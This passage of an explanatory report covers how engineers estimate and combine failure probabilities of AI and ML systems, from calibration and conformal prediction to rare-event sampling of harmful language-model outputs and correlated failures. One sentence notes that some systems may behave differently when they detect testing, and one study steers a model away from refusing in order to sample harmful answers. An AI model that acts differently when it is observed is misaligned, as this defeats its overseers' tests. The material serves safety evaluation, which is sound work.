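The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as the expected difference between confidence and accuracy. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 6 percentage points. An analyst who estimated the failure rate from the model's confidence would expect 130 wrong answers (13 per cent), but there are 190 (19 per cent).

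*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does.

Engineers can correct a model's confidence with *temperature scaling*. They divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on a set of labelled examples. This works well as long as new inputs resemble those examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models that classify satellite images. On images with heavy artificial cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The number came from clear images, which contained no information about the effect of cloud. Combining several models helped somewhat, and a different type of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but neither solved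 the problem.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that several common methods of correcting confidence scores improved calibration on familiar images and under mild disturbances, but under severe shift they made it worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. Confidence is also an unreliable sign that accuracy has fallen. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which calibration deteriorated even where models kept much of their accuracy, and confidence-based estimates of accuracy got worse.

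Even when a model's confidence scores are wrong, their ranking may still be useful, because an operator can send the least confident answers to a human. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a case where the ranking also failed. On a much harder set of biomedical questions, the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was about 0.5, no better than chance. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

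### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled images and wants the set to include the true label 90 per cent of the time. For each image, the engineer calculates a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The 90th-smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set includes every label with a score no higher than the threshold.

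The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99. The score of its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. This is true for any model, but a poor model will produce large sets that are of little use.

The argument requires the images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if, for instance, the first 99 images come from summer and the new one from winter. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes an adjustment that recovers some of the lost coverage on standard image datasets but makes the prediction sets larger.

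Without an adjustment, coverage can fall sharply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, using prediction sets meant to include the right answer for 90 per cent of patients. The sets included it for up to 97 per cent of patients from the original source, but for only 22 to 25 per cent of those from a different population. One model gave a single, apparently certain answer for every patient in the new population, and about three-quarters were wrong. The paper sensibly recommends tracking coverage as a warning of shift, but the operator can calculate coverage only once the true diagnoses are known, which may be too late for the first patients.

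The loss of coverage under distribution shift is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 per cent in some tasks and by more than 70 per cent in others. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for all eight, but the strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, and engineers can check this before deployment. Eight tasks from one field are too few to establish this check as a reliable test, but it is promising, and a wider set of 16 tasks in nine fields gave a similar result.

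### Rare and severe cases

A model can be well calibrated on average and still perform very poorly in the situations that matter most. A detector that reports 99 per cent confidence in each of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and misses the pedestrian in 100 of them, is perfectly calibrated overall. But 40 of those misses could come from just 50 encounters with people pushing bicycles at night, a failure rate of 80 per cent. A situation that accounts for 1 in 1,000 inputs can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the expected calibration error, even if the model is always certain and always wrong there.

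Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups. If nine images in ten are from daytime, a method achieves 90 per cent coverage when its prediction sets contain the correct label for every daytime image and no night-time image. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but they need enough labelled examples from the rare groups.

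Strict safety targets make it difficult to check whether test results apply in use. To guarantee 99.99 per cent coverage, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 labelled examples, because with fewer it has to include every possible label. Checking that outputs with 99.99 per cent confidence fail only once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 such outputs without a failure, as many as testing the failure rate directly would take. Neither method avoids the need for data about rare cases or takes account of how severe an error is.

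### Small input changes and new versions

Two inputs that mean the same to a person can produce different answers. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format of prompts for an older language model, LLaMA-2-13B, without changing their meaning. The model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A test that uses one format for every question could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

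To estimate how often a system will fail in use, the analyst needs to know how often people use each form of a question. Suppose a billing assistant answers a question correctly when a customer types it in one line, but always fails when the customer pastes it from an email. If 15 per cent of the customers who ask the question paste it, the failure probability for that question is 15 per cent, although a test using only the typed version would show no failures. If the test inputs are a fair sample of real messages, they already include these variations, and the analyst should not adjust for them again.

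Test results may also stop applying when the system changes. A version of a language-model service includes the model, the operator's instructions, the documents it can search, its filters and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Zhao cites a study in which ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. Even an improvement can invalidate part of a risk estimate. In another study that Zhao cites, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. An analyst who updated the model's error rate but kept the old probability of a human catching each error could underestimate the risk.

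Some systems may behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, so even a test with realistic inputs may not predict what they do in use.

### Signs that an estimate has expired

Zhao recommends recording a review date with each estimate, together with the changes that require an earlier reassessment. An operator should reconsider an estimate if any of these apply:

- **The system has changed.** This includes new training, sensors, image processing, prompts, searchable documents or filters. The operator needs new tests, or evidence that the old results still apply.
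- **The mix of demands has left the assumed range.** If the failure rate for each type of demand is still valid, the operator can recalculate the total without new tests.
- **A new kind of demand has appeared.** Changing the weights cannot help if the tests included no examples of it.
- **The monitor flags more inputs than it did during testing.** The operator should have people check a sample of them to find out whether failures have increased too.
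- **Recent labelled cases show worse calibration or coverage.** The operator should check each important situation separately, because the average may hide the change.
- **Failures in one situation exceed the upper bound for that situation.** This matters even if the overall rate is still within its limit.
- **The failure criterion or the judge has changed.** A new grading model can raise or lower the measured failure rate of an unchanged service.
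- **People use the output differently.** If radiologists start to skip scans that the software marks as clear, its misses will reach more patients.
- **The review date has passed.** Gradual changes may not trigger any of the other signs.

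## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

The accuracy of a direct test depends on the number of failures it produces, not the number of runs. If a failure has probability *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* independent runs is about 1/√(*np*) of the true value, so a test with 100 expected failures has a typical error of 10 per cent. Estimating a probability of one in a billion that accurately takes about 100 billion runs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

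Engineers can greatly reduce the number of tests needed by choosing which inputs to run, building up to the failure in stages, or extrapolating from near misses. Each approach relies on an assumption to make up for the missing failure data.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous inputs more common in the test than in real use, then corrects for the difference. Let *P*(*x*) again be the probability of input *x* in use, *F*(*x*) equal 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not, and *Q*(*x*) be the probability of choosing *x* in the test. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by *Q*(*x*) changes nothing:

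$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x)$$

The sum on the right is an average over inputs drawn from *Q*. An engineer can therefore draw *n* inputs from *Q*, give each failure the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*. The estimate is correct on average if *Q*(*x*) is above zero for every input that can occur in use and cause a failure.

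Suppose low sun behind a pedestrian occurs in 1 of 10,000 simulated encounters, and the detector then fails 1 per cent of the time. If it never fails otherwise, its failure probability is one in a million. The engineer puts low sun into half of 1,000 runs and sees about five failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 45 per cent of the estimate. Direct testing would need about 5 million runs for the same accuracy.

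The engineer has to know *P*(*x*), which in this example is how often low sun occurs. If low sun is twice as common as assumed, the true failure probability is twice the estimate.

The ideal *Q* would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every failure would then have the same weight, and the estimate would have no sampling error. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that constructing this *Q* requires knowing the probability the engineer is trying to find. Engineers instead choose an approximation based on what they know about the system, or train one.

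### Failures the sampler misses

Suppose the detector also fails in ordinary light when a pedestrian carries a large umbrella, which happens once in 100,000 runs. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million. The 500 runs in ordinary light have a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a failure. In nearly every test, the estimate therefore stays around 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 0.45 in a million. The standard error is calculated from the failures that occurred, so it does not show that the estimate is eleven times too low.

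If an umbrella failure did occur, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. These rare jumps would make the average over many repeated tests correct, but a team usually runs the test only once. If the engineer had put low sun into all 1,000 runs, *Q* would be zero for ordinary light, and even the average would be wrong.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. A common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, measures how evenly the weight is spread over the observed samples. It can be high even when the samples cover only one route to the failure.

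Reusing samples steered towards one rare event can greatly underestimate the probability of a wider event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used two methods that steer sampling towards a chosen event to estimate how often a small language model writes very toxic stories. The estimates were within 8 per cent of a direct count from a large sample. Liu and colleagues then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples to estimate the probability of the wider event, which was 289 in a million. The two estimates were 58 and 61 per cent too low, because the samplers had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

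### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Au and Beck proposed it in 2001, according to *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021). It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. If *F*₁ is the event of passing a mild threshold, *F*₂ a stricter one, and *F*ₘ the failure itself, then

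$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run, say, 1,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the operational profile, and set the first threshold so that the worst 100 runs pass it.
2. Make small random changes to the inputs of those 100 runs to create 900 more. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the inputs in realistic proportions, and reject any that falls back below the threshold.
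3. Set the next threshold at the worst 100 of the new 1,000.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure, then multiply the shares.

If a collision is six such steps away, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 900, or 5,500 runs. If all the runs at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23 per cent, and direct testing would need more than 18 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because the modified runs resemble the ones they came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that the estimate can be substantially wrong with too few samples at each level.

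Subset simulation also depends on the choice of score. Suppose the car gives pedestrians plenty of room in almost every run, but drives at full speed into the rare pedestrian it fails to detect. The procedure then has few near misses to build on, and at the first threshold it may discard the runs most like the fatal one. A better score might be the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present.

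*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, describes a version that learns realistic traffic scenarios from recorded data before it searches for dangerous ones. Practitioners told the reviewers they already used similar techniques, but said the large number of variables in a traffic scenario was a key limitation.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system can fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. It gets more reward for likely events and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Each event's reward is the logarithm of its probability, so the total reward is highest for the most likely path to failure.

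Researchers used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the FAA was developing it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes searches for the most likely near mid-air collisions between two or three aircraft, and compares ACAS X with the older system, TCAS. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a later application, which found a predicted turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended.

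Subset simulation estimates the probability of failure, whereas adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures, and the probability of one example can be far below the total. If an encounter has 50 random steps and each step on the most likely failure path has a probability of one half, that path has a probability of about one in a million billion. The probability of a collision could still be one in a million if a billion similar paths exist. Engineers can still use the examples for estimation by designing an importance sampler that favours the conditions they reveal. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, cautions that neither probability estimation nor stress testing guarantees how a system will perform, because they may not cover every scenario.

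### Error in the simulator

All these methods estimate how often the system fails in the simulator. If the simulated camera handles low sun too well, so that the detector fails in low sun 1 per cent of the time in simulation but 3 per cent on the road, the estimated rate of low-sun failures is a third of the true rate. Running more simulations narrows the error bar around the wrong value. If low sun is also five times as common on the road as in the simulator, the two errors multiply and the estimate is a fifteenth of the true rate.

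Small inaccuracies in a simulator matter more for rarer events. Suppose the simulator draws errors in the car's estimate of a pedestrian's distance from a normal distribution, and a collision happens if the error exceeds five of the simulator's standard deviations in one direction. The simulated probability is about 0.29 in a million. If the real errors have a standard deviation 10 per cent larger, the true probability is about 2.7 in a million, more than nine times as high. If the threshold were two standard deviations, the true probability would be 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent in the simulator.

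A simulator can therefore match ordinary driving and still be badly wrong about collisions. A better check is to recreate the dangerous condition in reality. If the detector fails 1 per cent of the time in low sun, 1,000 staged encounters with a dummy pedestrian should produce about ten failures, enough to reveal a large discrepancy with the simulator. Engineers can use fleet recordings to estimate separately how common low sun is.

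### Rare outputs of language models

Testers can run a language model itself instead of a simulation of it, which removes this source of error, but they still need realistic prompts and a reliable judge of the outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set an early benchmark for rare-event methods on such models. They fed random prompts to three very small models and estimated how often a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) would be each model's top choice to come next. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

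Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the token. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The more successful of these was quadratic logit decomposition. It splits each internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across runs, turning 65,000 runs into over 4 billion artificial ones.

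Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. The score is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Simple activation extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
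| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token changed independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens changed in combination | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and changing tokens in combination helped most on the largest model. Quadratic logit decomposition stopped improving even with many more samples, so its error came from the assumption of independence. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. For example, if a model calculated a secure hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output. But we could still easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

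The losses in the table look better than a user could expect, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. They did this because many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a user would not have those probabilities, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. They also tried a method related to subset simulation on the models' internal values. It was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. But quadratic logit decomposition scored better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily. Some of the new method's large underestimates came from assuming the wrong distribution for the internal values.

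Later work estimated the probability of whole answers rather than single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word, but to 74 per cent at least once when its answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times. To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered a model's internal values to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. This matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Direct sampling cannot confirm the method's estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 samples would usually contain no harmful answer at that rate.

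Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause many answers part-way, copy the promising ones, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' weights so that the total weight stays the same. This resembles subset simulation applied to partly written text. In one test, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, a modest gain, but they could reuse the samples for the wider definition of toxicity with an error of only 1 to 2 per cent in most versions.

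### Extrapolating from the worst scores

*Extreme value theory* describes how the highest values in a large sample behave. For many distributions, once a threshold is high enough, the share of values above it falls by a roughly constant factor each time it rises by one unit. Suppose a failure is a danger score above 7 and, in 1,000 tests, 100 score above 2, ten above 3 and one above 4. The share falls tenfold with each unit, so extending the pattern to 7 gives an estimated failure probability of one in a million. This estimate doesn't require observing a failure, but it assumes that the pattern continues from 4 to 7.

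In a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to language models. Their score for each query is based on its *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random answer to the query shows a given behaviour. If *p* is that probability, the score is *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation:

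$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives a forecast of the highest score among *n* queries. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The line then continues like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
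|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as an evaluation and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because its probability is quick to calculate. The models tested were early versions of Claude.

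The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. When forecasting for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

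A smaller, more realistic experiment counted any answer that contained a key term, such as an ingredient, and measured the probability of such an answer to each query by sampling 100 to 500 answers. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When forecasts used 1,000 queries to predict the probability that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful sentence, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

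The simulated deployments were up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Services that handle billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the tests did not cover users who change their behaviour after release.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. For all eleven models they tried, it underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast for 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the second set was only eight times as large.

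They trace such errors to two assumptions, that the line stays straight beyond the observed scores and that the evaluation includes the kinds of input that produce the highest scores in deployment. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the other prompts may provide no information about it. Random variation in the top scores usually has the opposite effect, making the forecast too high.

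Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. An operator would still need to recheck the forecast if users started sending prompts unlike those in the training set.

### Checking the assumptions on common events

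A team can try each method on an event common enough to count before relying on it for a rare one.

| Method | Assumption in place of missing failures | Test on common events |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The sampler reaches every important way of failing | Estimate a broader failure, such as any late braking, and compare it with a direct count |
| Subset simulation | The score leads to every important kind of failure | Count directly how often runs pass an intermediate threshold, such as the 1-in-1,000 level |
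| Adaptive stress testing | The search finds the most likely failure path | Use a simplified system small enough to list every path |
| Activation extrapolation | The fitted distribution remains accurate for rare outputs | Compare estimates for common outputs with their observed frequencies |
| Extreme value extrapolation | The trend continues and no new kind of input appears | Forecast the highest scores in a large test set from a small part of it |

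For importance sampling, the team should choose the broader event before designing the sampler and include that event in the search. Otherwise the comparison may fail for the reason Liu and colleagues demonstrated, even if the estimate for the original event is accurate. For extreme value extrapolation, the team should also hold out whole categories, such as every prompt in one language, because a random split puts examples from each category in both parts and makes the forecast look more reliable than it is.

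These tests take more computation as the event gets rarer, but Yang and colleagues found a way to check much smaller probabilities. They chose events such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an answer. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears, or until the answer ends if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears in an answer. This method gave accurate reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

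They used these values to test a sampler, a copy of the model retrained to produce the target more often. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training. On GPT-2, a small older model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in 10 million.

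Such a test shows that a sampler can estimate very small probabilities when a good signal guides it, here the probability of the target token. For an event such as an agent deleting a customer's data, the team has to choose a substitute signal, for example the probability of a delete command. A sampler guided only by that signal may miss cases where the agent loses the data by overwriting it. The team could check for this by making both kinds of data loss common in a test environment, then comparing the sampler's estimate with a direct count.

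## Combining probabilities when failures share causes

Multiplying the estimated failure probabilities of a few mediocre components in a fault tree can make the system appear to fail only once in a million demands. Most of that improvement disappears if one condition makes several components fail together.

### The sign detector with dependent images

With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, Pai's taxiway component misses a No Entry sign with a probability of about 0.00005 if misses in its 12 images are independent, which is well within the limit of 0.0002. But if the network finds the sign in either all 12 images or none, the same miss rate per image gives the component a 0.1 probability of missing the sign, about 2,000 times as high.

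Real signs probably fall somewhere in between. If a share *c* of signs have a single fate for all their images and the rest have independent images, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = 0.1\,c + 0.00005\,(1-c)$$

This reaches 0.0002 when *c* is 0.0015, so the component exceeds its limit once shared fates affect more than about 0.15 per cent of signs, or 1 in 670. Signs so faded that the network never detects them would reach the limit at a lower rate, about 1 in 6,700.

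Weak dependence spread over all signs can have the same harmful effect. In the next table, each sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1) with an average of 0.1.

| Correlation between two images of a sign | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses nearly the whole allowance, and one of 0.1 exceeds the limit by a factor of 40. Measuring the miss rate per image would not reveal either problem, so the developer also has to count missed signs.

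### Why failures coincide

Glare or fog usually affects many images in a row. Two models trained on the same data share its gaps, such as too few images of people pushing bicycles at night. Products built on the same base model can inherit its weaknesses, even if different companies adapted it.

Some inputs are simply hard for every model. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a model from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. For two models developed separately,

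$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The probability that two models both fail on an input is the product of their failure probabilities plus the variance of *θ*, the probability that a model fails on a given input. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each model independently fails on 10 per cent of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each model then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a million chance that both fail, but the true probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about conventional software in 1985.

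### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

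Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer had checked for only one of these angles.

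Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too few acceptance tests, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the programmers' own testing, and that the critics had published no statistical test of independence for their own programs. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had meanwhile rejected the hypothesis of independent failures for another 20 programs.

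An experiment on one small problem cannot show how strong the dependence will be elsewhere, so the critics' objection about scale was reasonable. However, anyone who multiplies the failure rates needs evidence of independence, and the critics did not supply it. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed about 4 times in 100,000, one-eighteenth the rate of the average single program. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about one in a million.

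Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students.

| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
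| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents. Groups of three that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, probably because two of their members had made this mistake. Voting looks better than it should in this comparison because one program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, while the other 47 programs average only 173 each.

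### Errors shared by language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much using different models improves the results of voting. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24 per cent of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a safety system may most need its backup.

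A vote among models can still give the right answer when several of them fail, provided their wrong answers differ, but failing models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies, so an operator cannot assume that a second leading model will make different mistakes.

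In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even if their errors are unrelated, but when errors are so often identical, the majority has little chance to correct them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three models predicting share prices were nearly always right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.96, their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

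Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no weakness, because an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Unforeseeable events may explain part of the models' correlation, and the human range comes from a different study, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

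### Adding the shared cause to the calculation

The *beta-factor* method, which engineers use for redundant hardware, attributes a share *β* of each channel's failures to causes that disable every channel at once. For two channels that each fail with probability *p*,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If *p* is 0.001 and *β* is 5 per cent, the shared part is 50 in a million and the independent part is about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, compared with one in a million if the channels failed independently. A third channel with the same shared cause would barely help, because it would reduce only the independent part.

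Engineers can estimate *β* for hardware from failure records or from a checklist of shared features, such as location and maintenance. They can estimate it for two neural networks by running both on the same inputs and comparing their failures. If each network misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters, and 50 of those are the same pedestrians, *β* is about 5 per cent.

This estimate is unreliable when coincident failures are too rare to appear in testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes three hypothetical programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300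 times too low.

If engineers know the shared cause, they can represent it as a node in a *Bayesian network*. They give each component a failure probability for each state of that node, and multiply these probabilities only within a state. This table shows the calculation for the car with a camera, a radar and a driver, using invented numbers whose averages match the earlier fault tree.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Driver too late | All three, per million encounters |
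|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.6 |

The total is 7.8 in a million, whereas multiplying the averages gives 3 in a million. Fog accounts for over 90 per cent of the collisions in this example, so slowing the car in fog would help far more than improving the camera in clear weather. The calculation still assumes that failures are independent within each row, which would be wrong if, for example, dark clothing hid people from both camera and driver.

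*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same structure for nine AI workers that vote and sometimes enter a state of shared failure. If this state occurs in 5 per cent of cases and raises each worker's error rate from 10 to 80 per cent, a single worker is wrong 13.5 per cent of the time and the majority about 5 per cent. Adding workers cannot reduce the majority's error rate further, because the majority is nearly always wrong in the shared state. *Odds Law* (2026) describes a related limit. If votes have a correlation of 0.1, the result from a thousand voters is no steadier than the result from about ten independent ones.

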